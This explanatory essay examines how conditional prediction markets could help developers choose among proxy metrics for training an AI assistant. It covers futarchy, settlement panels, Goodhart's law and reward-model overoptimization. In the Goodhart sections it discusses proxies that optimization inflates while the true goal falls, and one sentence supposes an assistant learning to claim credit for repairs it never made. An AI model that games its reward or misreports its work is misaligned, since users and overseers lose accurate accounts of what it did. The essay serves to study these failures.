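# Using conditional prediction markets to choose among proxy metrics for AI goals

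## Goals, metrics and markets that forecast under a condition

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organisation optimises or regulates in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Governments track gross domestic product (GDP) because they want their citizens to be well off, and schools track test scores because they want educated children. Developers of artificial intelligence want a system that is "helpful" or "safe", but neither term specifies a measurement, so they train the system to do well on something they can count, such as the share of answers that users rate highly, the share of test tasks that the system completes, or the marks that hired graders give. Regulators who want safe systems have the same difficulty, so they write rules about reported incidents or failed safety tests.

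When several candidate metrics look equally sensible, choosing among them depends partly on predicting what would happen if each were adopted. For example, a developer might want to know whether a year spent raising user ratings would make the system more helpful than a year spent improving its completion of test tasks. Engineers, users and outside researchers each have some of the evidence, but no one has all of it. A prediction market combines their evidence into one number, and a conditional prediction market produces a separate number for each option.

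### How a price comes to stand for a probability

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event 80 percent likely expects to gain 10 cents on each contract she buys, and a trader who thinks it 60 percent likely expects to gain as much by selling. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed most of the mechanisms described below, reads a price of 70 cents as a consensus among potential traders that the chance is about 70 percent (*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, 2007). The exchange runs no risk because it can issue contracts in pairs for $1, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it does not, and it will owe $1 on exactly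 one of each pair.

Another economist, Charles Manski, objected in 2004 that this reading of prices had little theory behind it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied some. They took a trader with wealth w who puts the probability of the event at q, faces a price p, and has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a trader does best by buying

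w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means that she sells. Every contract bought is a contract sold, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders, and they do so only when p equals the average belief, with each belief weighted by its holder's wealth. Two equally rich traders who believe 50 and 80 percent will settle on 65 cents. If the more optimistic one has three times the money, the price is 72.5 cents.

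With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, though usually not by much. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs over a range of ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one point. The exception is the case Manski had used, in which traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own. In that case, a price of 33 cents means only that about a third of the traders think the event is more than 33 percent likely.

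Prediction markets have a good but uneven record. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites an average election-eve error of 1.33 percentage points on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange for election bets, and the finding that those markets did better than polls more than 100 days ahead. Calibration is a stricter test. In a calibrated market, about 70 percent of the contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, checked calibration on 23 million sports trades from the American exchange Kalshi and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but badly calibrated as expiry approached. Errors also tend to concentrate at very low and very high prices. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026)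 describes an older analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated the outsiders and underrated the favourites. A difference between prices of 3 and 6 cents therefore deserves less trust than one between 45 and 60 cents.

### Bets that come with a refund

In a conditional market, traders also name a condition in advance. If the condition fails, the market is void, and the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. Hanson's *Policy Markets*, the posting that introduced the idea, used the 1996 American presidential election as an example. Traders would bet on whether the United States would go to war in two markets, one void unless Bill Clinton won and the other void if he did. The difference between the two prices would estimate whether war was more or less likely if Clinton won.

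The same arrangement can also be used to choose a metric. Suppose a developer is considering training its assistant on user ratings. An exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if a panel of outside experts judges the assistant helpful a year later. The contract is void unless the developer adopts user ratings. The panel's verdict is the settlement outcome, the later and more trusted measurement that determines who gets paid. A trader buys one contract for 40 cents. The contract can end in three ways.

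| What happens | Trader receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adopts user ratings and the panel finds the assistant helpful | $1.00 | +$0.60 |
| The developer adopts user ratings and the panel finds it unhelpful | nothing | −$0.40 |
| The developer adopts some other metric, so the contract is void | $0.40 refund | $0.00 |

If a is the chance that the developer adopts user ratings, and r is the chance of a favourable verdict if it does, the trader's expected gain is a × (0.60r − 0.40(1 − r)), which simplifies to a × (r − 0.40). She breaks even when r is 40 percent, whatever the value of a. The refund makes this true. Without it, the contract would pay only if the developer adopted user ratings and the panel approved, so its fair price would be a × r. A low price could then mean either that the metric is bad or only that the developer is unlikely to adopt it.

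The factor a still affects how much effort traders make. A trader who puts r at 50 percent expects a profit of 10 cents per contract if adoption is certain, but only 1 cent if its chance is one in ten. In both cases the exchange holds her 40 cents in the meantime. Hanson listed this among the objections to his own scheme. He replied that other traders might still come to support an unlikely proposal before the deadline, which leaves some reward, but he conceded that this might not be enough given trading costs.

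Exchanges can avoid processing refunds by splitting each dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of adopted or not and helpful or not. Traders then swap the contract "pays $1 if adopted and helpful" for some fraction of the contract "pays $1 if adopted". If a is the probability of adoption and r is the probability of a helpful outcome given adoption, the first contract is worth a × r and the second is worth a, so they trade at the fraction r. The outcome can also be a score. If the panel gives one between 0 and 1, the contract can pay that score in dollars, and its price becomes an estimate of the average score if the developer adopts the metric.

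### Letting the prices choose

A decision market is a set of conditional markets on the same outcome, one for each option, whose prices inform or determine a choice. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest price. Suppose the expected panel scores are 0.62 for user ratings, 0.55 for completed tasks and 0.48 for graders' marks. The developer adopts user ratings, and the markets on the other two metrics are void. A year later, the panel's score settles the bets on user ratings, but there is no way to check whether 0.55 and 0.48 were good forecasts.

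Hanson's examples show how much detail is needed to define "highest". In one, a company's charter obliges the board to dismiss the chief executive if the company's stock is worth clearly more in a market conditional on dismissal than in a market conditional on keeping the executive. "Clearly" might mean that for 90 percent of the last week of a quarter, the best offer to buy in the first market exceeded the best offer to sell in the second. In another, a central bank runs three markets each week on a published formula of growth, unemployment and inflation, with one market conditional on raising interest rates, one on lowering them and one on leaving them unchanged. The central bank's situation is closer to that of a developer with several metrics to compare, but the bank faces the same choice every week and can learn from a long run of settled bets, which the developer may not be able to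 do.

Conditional prices of this kind have existed for some time, but only as information that no one was obliged to act on. According to Hanson, traders on the Iowa markets have been able since 1996 to combine prices into estimates of each party's vote share given various nominees of the other party. In 1996 those estimates suggested that Bob Dole, whom the Republicans nominated, was a weak candidate against Clinton, because the prices always favoured some other Republican.

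### Where the idea came from

Hanson posted the proposal on April 25, 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he described it as a combination of two familiar ideas. The first is that speculative markets gather scattered information well, and the second, from decision theory, is that information has value mainly when it bears on a particular decision. Together, they suggest that the most useful thing to bet on is what would follow from each choice. He developed this in a short 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and in a talk of the same title that October. His main example in the talk (Hanson, 1999) was the level of crime conditional on gun control. He also paired school vouchers with test scores and the choice of advertising agency with sales.

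From 2000 Hanson extended the scheme to whole governments under the name futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a formal measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Hanson calls this measure GDP+ because it might start from GDP and add things like leisure, lifespan and the environment. Speculators would bet on the measure conditional on each proposed policy. Under the basic rule in his short manifesto, *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when market estimates clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

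Hanson describes his case for the proposal as an engineer's. His 2007 paper contains no formal model or statistical analysis of the proposal. He works through thirty-three design problems and argues only that the idea is plausible enough to justify the next prototype. The paper's strongest evidence concerns ordinary forecasting. Market prices came closer than national polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and closer than Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts to its printer sales in 6 cases of 8. Those traders were predicting events that their own prices did not decide, so the results don't show whether prices would be as accurate if they determined policy. Hanson wrote in 2026 that organisations had been hard to persuade and that trials had begun only in the last few years.

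### Two meanings of "if"

A conditional price is a forecast of what to expect if A, where "if A" can mean either "if we learn that A is true" or "if we make A happen". Suppose a commuter carries an umbrella when the morning weather forecast looks bad. It rains on 20 percent of all days, but on 70 percent of the days she carries the umbrella. A neighbour who sees her leave with it should put the chance of rain at 70 percent. If her employer made her carry an umbrella every day, it would still rain on 20 percent of days.

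If Y is the outcome and A is the option, statisticians write the conditional forecast as E[Y | A] and the causal forecast as E[Y | do(A)]. The first is the outcome to expect on learning that someone has chosen A, and the second is the outcome to expect if someone imposes A regardless of circumstances. In the umbrella example, the conditional forecast is 0.7 and the causal forecast is 0.2. A developer choosing a metric needs the causal forecast to know what adopting the metric would bring about, but a contract that is void unless the developer adopts the metric rewards traders for estimating the conditional one. The two forecasts may often be equal, but they differ when the choice reflects information that is not yet in the price. Hanson calls this gap decision selection bias in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

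### When the measure is itself the choice

Futarchy takes the measure of success as given. In the version described in the World Bank's *vote on values but bet on policies*, citizens vote on the metric they care about most and markets pick policies to raise it. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wanted to reform how democracies gather information and "leave the value part alone". He goes further in the 2007 paper, where he argues that markets should have no power over proposals that substantially alter how welfare is measured, because speculators would approve a policy that raised the official welfare figure by changing how statisticians compute it.

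Hanson's scheme has a provision that comes close to letting a developer use a market to choose among user ratings, completed tasks and graders' marks, although such a choice seems to be what he rules out. Most decisions are too small to change national welfare visibly, so he would let speculators approve a general policy under which narrower markets decide particular cases by narrower measures. Whether to build a given stadium might then depend on bets about regional welfare, or about the stadium's profits. One market, which pays out on the broad measure, thus selects the narrow measure that another will use. The choice of a narrow measure becomes a question of belief because the broad measure can settle the bet.

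User ratings could relate to helpfulness as stadium profits relate to national welfare, if someone can eventually measure helpfulness in a way that people trust more than any of the candidate metrics. Hanson could assume a broad measure of welfare because nations already compile GDP and, in his view, can tell rich and contented countries from poor and miserable ones. No such figure exists yet for "helpful" or "safe". It is still unknown whether one can be produced in time to pay the traders, and whether the market prices would then be good enough to guide the choice of metric.

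## What outcome would settle the bets

A conditional market has nothing to forecast until its operator names the measurement that will decide who gets paid. Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer its customers' support questions and wants the assistant to be "helpful". It has three candidate metrics:

- **Metric A:** the rating a user gives right after the chat.
- **Metric B:** the share of problems still solved after seven days.
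- **Metric C:** the scores that hired graders give against a written rubric.

The company opens one conditional market for each candidate metric. Six months after release, it draws 500 conversations at random and gives them to a panel of experts who do not know which metric it used. The panel's average score, from 0 to 100, settles the bets.

The company could have settled the bets on a different outcome, and the ranking might have changed. Here are invented forecasts for three possible outcomes.

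| Settlement outcome | Train on A | Train on B | Train on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel score after six months | 61 | 70 | 66 |
| Customers who renew within a year | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| Average user rating, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Every forecast in the table could be accurate, even though B wins on the first row and A wins on the other two. A's win on the last row means little because training on user ratings is an obvious way to raise them, so the settlement outcome has to differ from the candidate metrics. The market can rank the candidates only after someone chooses a row as the settlement outcome, which is itself a choice of measure.

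### The regress of measures

This suggests an argument that markets cannot solve the company's problem at all:

1. "Helpful" does not specify a measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the point for abstract concepts in general: they have no directly observable scores that everyone accepts, so nobody can validate a measure by comparing it with the true values.
2. A market can pay only on something that someone measures.
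3. The market therefore ranks metrics by their expected effect on the settlement outcome, however well or badly that outcome reflects helpfulness.
4. The settlement outcome is itself a proxy for helpfulness, and someone had to prefer it to other proxies.
5. Choosing well among proxies is the very problem that the company wanted the market to solve.
6. A second market could compare settlement outcomes, but it would need a settlement outcome of its own, and so would a third.

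It seems right that the chain either never ends or ends at a measure that someone picked without a market. Whether this matters depends on premise 5, which treats choosing a settlement outcome as the same problem as choosing a training metric. But the two have different requirements. Training might need scores for a million answers, which would take 500,000 hours if three experts spent ten minutes each on every answer. The same experts can read 500 conversations in 250 hours. Training also needs scores quickly, and the panel reports after six months. And because the company never trains the assistant on the panel's scores, it has had less chance to learn to exploit the panel's blind spots.

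A measure can therefore be too slow and expensive to optimise every day and still be good enough to settle bets once. The market forecasts the result before the company has to commit to a metric. This argument holds only if the panel is closer to the goal than the candidate metrics are, and market prices can't show whether it is.

The company can also check the panel against other evidence, using a framework that Wallach and colleagues borrow from the social sciences. The framework separates a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures the definition, and the resulting numbers. The company would first write down what it means by "helpful", perhaps that the customer's problem goes away and the customer understands why. It could then check whether the panel's procedure looks reasonable to customers, whether its scores agree with other measures of helpfulness,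 and whether they predict what helpfulness ought to predict, such as fewer repeat complaints. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so a panel that judged last year's billing assistant well might judge a medical one badly.

### Bets that an expert panel settles

Academics have bet on a costly expert judgement, Britain's Research Excellence Framework, in which panels of academics grade the research of every university department in the country. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) invited researchers and doctoral students in chemistry to bet on the 2014 scores of chemistry departments. Sixteen people took part, each with points worth £30. They traded for two weeks and collected their winnings shortly after the results came out.

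The market's forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the panels' scores. A plain average of the same people's survey answers did slightly better, at 0.80, and the departments' scores from the previous assessment, in 2008, reached 0.84. The market had smaller errors than the survey, but Munafo and colleagues attribute part of this to its starting prices, which happened to suit the weaker departments that few people traded on. So people will bet on what a panel will decide, and the bets can settle without much trouble, but this trial gives little reason to prefer a market to a survey. The chemists also had an easier task because the research already existed, whereas the company's traders would have to predict what a metric will do to an assistant that nobody has trained yet.

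The trial also shows why the 500 conversations should be chosen at random. Departments could choose which of their eligible staff to submit. Departments that submitted a smaller share tended to beat the survey's forecast (correlation −0.68), though there was no clear pattern for the market's forecasts. A company that picked its own conversations could raise its score in the same way.

Random sampling leaves little noise. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 500 scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The choice of panelists can affect the average far more.

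### Two panels, one assistant

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They used the same rubric, with eight five-point scales, after practising together for 90 minutes. Real differences between the answers accounted for between 9 and 30 percent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the scale, and anything below 40 percent counts as poor. The most lenient psychiatrist's average rating was 0.55 points above the strictest one's, which is about 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or roughly fifteen times the sampling error above.

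The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. Of the 170 answers that the most lenient psychiatrist scored 4 on this scale, the strictest scored 163 a 2. In interviews, the strictest explained that they gave high marks only if the assistant explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient said it was enough for the assistant to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

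Suppose some of the company's customers write in distress, and the company could recruit either a lenient or a strict panel. Users find the reminders tedious, so training on user ratings removes them, while the graders' rubric requires them. The lenient panel might give 74 to the assistant trained on ratings and 70 to the one trained on the rubric. The strict panel might give them 45 and 68. Separate markets for each panel could forecast all four scores correctly and still favour different metrics.

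Bets can help with the part of this disagreement about how often an assistant trained on user ratings would include the reminder, because anyone with good evidence can profit by correcting the price. Whether an answer without the reminder deserves a 4 or a 2 is a dispute about values that no later observation can resolve, so traders could bet only on which panel the company will appoint. Wallach and colleagues similarly distinguish conceptual debates, about whether a definition captures what people want, from operational ones, about whether an instrument measures the definition.

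It can be hard to tell at first whether a disagreement is about predictions or principles. The third psychiatrist cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer may lead someone to close the chat and never try again. That reason is a prediction, so a company could open a market on whether users seek help within a month, and the other two psychiatrists might change their marks if the prediction came true. Jafari and colleagues read the disagreement as mostly one of principle, which seems right for the reminder because the ratings were so regular and the stated reasons so clear. Three raters are too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, though, and a panel judging questions about invoices would probably agree more. Even in this study, the ratings diverged less on answers about attention deficit disorder than on those about suicide.

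Averaging does not remove the problem. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, a mark that neither psychiatrist gave, and choosing the weights means deciding whose standard counts. The company can open markets on both panels' scores at little cost. If both sets of markets rank the same metric first, the company can leave the dispute unresolved, but otherwise someone has to choose between the panels' standards.

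### Hanson's five ways to choose

In futarchy, Hanson gives this choice to elected representatives. He compares that arrangement with four others in *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*. All five only settle how to trade off the measured quantities on a given list. But the company does not yet know which quantities belong on the list.

Under Hanson's default, a legislature keeps editing an explicit formula. He favours this as the conservative option because nations already choose most things this way, and people can judge a proposal better when it changes only one part of their world. In the company, a committee might settle on 70 percent panel score and 30 percent renewals. This assumes the committee represents the people the assistant serves. The approach can fail if members bargain and each adds a favourite term, and Hanson worries in *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* that complicated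 measures leave more room for corruption and gaming. Frequent edits are also a problem because traders hold assets tied to the formula in force when they traded. Each new version adds another kind of asset, and the old ones stay in circulation until all their measurements have come in.

The second option is market value. A nation would make citizenship tradable and add up the prices of all citizenships, land and other assets. Hanson compares this to an apartment complex maximising its net rents. For the company, the equivalent is its share price. Market value is simple and available daily, but using it assumes that whatever matters to people affects what someone will pay. If customers cannot easily switch suppliers, the assistant could get worse without affecting the share price. Market value also gives little weight to the distant future. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit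 of $100 a century from now is worth 76 cents today. This is also Hanson's main reservation, and he would put a large weight on some remote goal, such as a million people living in space.

In the third method, officials repeatedly show a random citizen two random packages of measured quantities, ask which is better, and fit a function that predicts the answers. AI developers already do something very similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a "reward model" to their choices and trains the system on it. The method depends on people being able to judge combinations they have never lived with. It also fits one function to everyone, which averages out disagreements like the one between the psychiatrists.

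The last two methods add up numbers from individuals. In the first, each citizen submits a complete welfare function with values between 0 and 1. In the second, proposed by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, each citizen reports once a year how well their life has gone, on the same scale. Both methods assume that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's. They also reward exaggeration, because someone who answers only 0 or 1 moves the total further than someone who stays between 0.4 and 0.6. For the company, Merkle's method would mean asking customers once a year instead of right after each chat, which would at least give them time to find out whether the repair lasted.

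### Proxies for outcomes that take too long

Six months may be too soon to tell whether an assistant helped. It might solve problems so readily that customers never learn to use the product, and the harm might appear only after several years. Few traders will wait that long for their money. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Tereick suggests also asking a question that resolves sooner and whose answer is informative about the long-term one.

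Tereick's long-term question was whether an AI would have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years. The proxy was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. AI passed that test in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced gold-medal-level results on that year's problems. How much such a result should change the long-term forecast depends on the proxy's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive proxy when the long-term answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of a negative proxy when the long-term answer is no.

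Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that customers will or won't be better off after five years, and that a panel score above 65 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7. A score above 65 raises the chance that they will be better off from 50 to 73 percent, and a lower score reduces it to 22 percent. It is easy to get sensitivity without specificity, or the reverse. For example, whether AI will be superhuman in *five* years is a proxy with perfect specificity, because it can be positive only if the long-term answer is yes, but its sensitivity is so low that it is nearly useless.

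To find good proxies, Tereick would have subject experts write the questions and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. The experts can think of possibilities that others would miss, though they may be no better at judging how likely these are. The forecasters estimate how likely the proxy is to be positive, and how likely the long-term outcome is if the proxy is positive and if it is negative. The organiser can calculate the proxy's sensitivity and specificity from these estimates.

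The regress returns here, because forecasts about the long-term outcome cannot settle until that outcome is known. Tereick proposes a "truth serum", a payment rule that compares forecasters' answers with one another. The organiser pays each forecaster for accuracy on the proxy, then draws two other forecasters at random and finds the one whose proxy forecast was closer to hers. If that person's long-term forecast is also the closer of the two, nothing happens. If not, she pays a penalty. The rule assumes that the same underlying facts drive the proxy, the long-term outcome and what forecasters privately know. It would work badly where two people agree about the panel's score for one set of reasons but disagree about the five-year effects for another. Tereick presents all this as a collection of ideas, not finished research. A proxy chosen this way may also stop tracking the outcome once someone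 optimises it.

### Paying traders without any outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, go further and remove the settlement outcome altogether. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each report a probability. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the truth. If the previous forecast was p, a trader changed it to q, and the final forecast is r, she receives

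r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

times some sum of money. Say she raises the forecast from 50 to 70 percent. If the final forecast is 80 percent she earns 0.17 units, and if it is 40 percent she loses 0.17.

The last trader is a reasonable stand-in because she has seen everyone else's reports and has evidence of her own. But an earlier trader might try to mislead her. The design therefore pays the last k traders a flat fee and scores only those before them. A scored trader's influence on the final forecast fades as later traders add independent evidence. The number of later traders needed depends on how informative each trader's evidence is, on a scale δ from 0 (worthless) to 1 (decisive). If every piece of evidence a trader might see has at least a one-in-ten chance of turning up, whatever the truth, the paper's formula gives 16 later traders at a δ of 0.3 and 52 at a δ of 0.1 as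 enough to keep the distortion a trader can expect to cause in the last forecast below one percentage point. More than half of the departments in the chemistry market had four traders or fewer.

A self-resolving market is attractive to a company choosing a metric because it could pay traders for good forecasts about all three metrics, whereas an ordinary conditional market refunds every bet on the metrics the company rejects.

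The mechanism depends on strong assumptions. Traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered such markets for judging whether one claim is relevant to another, and concluded that truthful reporting requires the common prior. The mechanism also has equilibria in which everyone repeats the same number and learns nothing, although these pay zero, and others in which everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues leave empirical tests of the mechanism to future work.

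The mathematics also requires a true answer that exists but cannot be observed, such as the causal effect of a policy. The lenient and the strict psychiatrist differ in their standards, not in their evidence about a hidden fact. If they traded on whether an answer was "good", each would be paid for guessing the last trader's standard.

### Settling on submitted evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) keeps a settlement outcome but has traders supply the evidence that determines it. The main example is a market on which AI model is better at some task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, each model's score is the fraction it answers correctly. A lottery weighted by these scores then picks the winner, which settles the bets. The market also pays separately for good evidence, so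 a cautious person can contribute questions without betting. These payments are highest when prices are most uncertain.

The lottery is meant to discourage traders who have bet on one model from withholding questions that favour the other. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If two models answer 62 and 48 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the better one wins 94 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.05. But the guarantee against withholding is weak at that setting, because a trader with 50 questions might shift a model's chance of winning by up to 50 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.5, the limit falls to 5 points, but the better model wins only 57 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues respond that the organiser can ignore the draw and judge the models on the evidence, which is complete as long as traders had reason to submit all of it.

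That reading assumes that each question clearly counts for or against each model, and that someone keeps out false, irrelevant and duplicate ones. Other traders cannot check this because they have bets of their own. The paper proposes using a language model as judge and letting traders stake money to dispute its rulings. It acknowledges that the judge remains a central point of failure and calls verification the most pressing open problem. It also treats evidence as free to acquire.

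For the support assistant, the company would also have to train a trial version on each metric before testing anything, so forecasting would save much less work. The test questions would also come from traders, who would tend to submit ones on which the models differ, so they would represent what customers ask less well than 500 random conversations do. Using a random sample of real conversations would fix this, but someone would still have to mark the answers. If a language model marks them from written instructions, the company will be settling its bets with something close to metric C.

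## Why a metric can track a goal and still fail as a target

Without a market, the company could have the expert panel mark a few thousand of last year's conversations, check which candidate metric agrees best with the panel's marks, and train the assistant on that one. In an invented example, user ratings (metric A) have a correlation of 0.8 with the panel's marks across those conversations, and problems still solved after seven days (metric B) have a correlation of 0.6. The company then trains two copies of the assistant hard, one on each metric. The panel's average score, which was 60 before training, falls to 55 for the copy trained on A and rises to 68 for the copy trained on B.

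Metric A can track the panel best and still be the worse target because the correlations come from conversations that took place before anyone rewarded the assistant for high ratings, and training changes what the assistant does. If the company had asked traders which metric tracks the panel best, they would have correctly answered A, and the company would have adopted the worse metric. It needs to ask what the panel score will be after it has optimised each metric, and the question must specify how hard it will optimise.

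### Four ways for the relationship to break

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any target that backfires. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind these failures, which often occur together.

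Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A user's rating reflects how helpful the answer was, but also things like the user's mood, so the highest-rated answers tend to be ones that were helpful and also lucky. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then an answer that scores x points above average on the metric will, on average, be

x × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

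points above average on the goal. The fraction is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 makes it 0.64, and an answer rated 10 points above average is only 6.4 points better. The company gets less than the ratings promise. But as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out, the goal still rises whenever the metric does. And for the same degree of selection, the metric with the higher correlation always gives the larger gain. If this kind of noise were the only problem, the company would be right to choose A.

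*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise in the metric follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. This would happen if a metric were usually about right but occasionally gave a terrible answer an enormous score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. The hired graders' rubric (metric C) might give credit for every relevant step in an answer. Last year's answers had between two and eight steps, and those with more steps were more helpful. An assistant trained on the rubric might list forty, and customers would give up before they found the one they needed. This problem could not have shown up in last year's data because no answer was that long. *Embedded Agency*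 (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. The company might count a problem as solved if the customer does not write again within seven days. Customers stop writing when their problem is solved, but they may also stop when the support page hides the link for reopening a case. If managers hide the link to raise metric B, more customers will stay silent, but the assistant will solve no more problems than before.

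Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. A product team that earns a bonus for high ratings can ask for ratings only after chats that seem to have gone well. Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases with a story, possibly a legend, that authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The assistant could also be such a party if training teaches it to get credit for repairs it has not made.

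### Drugs that improved the metric

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of patients' health or survival. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, an often fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

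The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators assigned 755 to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but the investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs and deaths from arrhythmia were 3.6 times as high. In the final count, 63 patients had died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. A second trial, of a drug called ethmozine, also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug.

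The drugs removed the warning sign but also provoked fatal rhythms, so this looks like a causal failure. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that safety data from 1980 and 1985, before the trial, had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease. A market on deaths would have rewarded anyone who used that evidence, while a market on how well the drugs suppressed extra beats would have given nobody a reason to bring it up. It is impossible to know whether traders would have given it enough weight.

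### How far training can go before the score falls

Gao and colleagues measured a similar reversal in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers. The gold model corresponds to the company's panel, and the proxy to its metric.

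They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the experimenters keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model itself so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. To measure how far the optimised system had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain R in the gold score closely followed

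R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how much the optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. On both curves the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

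We can apply the best-of-n formula to the invented example of the company. The company has one model that predicts user ratings and another that predicts whether a problem will stay solved, and it uses one of them to pick the best of n answers. Let α be 16 for metric A and 12 for metric B, in proportion to their correlations with the panel, and let β be 6.19 for A and 3.21 for B.

| Answers to pick from | Panel score, picking by A | Panel score, picking by B |
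|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 69 | 68 |
| 16 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 68 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 68 |

Metric A is slightly better for a company that picks from 4 answers and much worse for one that picks from 1,000. The correlation correctly predicts which metric is ahead at the start but contains no information about β.

### What the contract has to say

Suppose a contract pays the panel score, in cents, if the company adopts metric A, but doesn't specify how many answers the company will pick from. A trader who expects it to pick from 4 answers will value the contract at 69 cents, and one who expects it to pick from 10,000 will value it at 55 cents, even though they agree completely about the metric. The price would mix traders' views of the metric with their guesses about the company's plans, and the company could not separate the two.

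The contract therefore has to state the optimisation strength. Specifying only a KL divergence is not enough, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The contract should also name the method and the model that the company will train. It might pay "the panel's average score after the company has trained this model on metric A, by this method, for 10,000 steps".

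Alternatively, the contract could state a rule for when to stop training. A small group of experts could mark a sample of conversations every week, and the company could stop when their marks begin to fall. In the table, the best result is 70 with metric A and 71 with metric B, so the choice of metric would hardly matter if training stopped at those points. The drawback is that the experts' marks would then influence the training, so these experts should not also be the panel that settles the bets. Otherwise, the company will begin to optimise the settlement outcome too.

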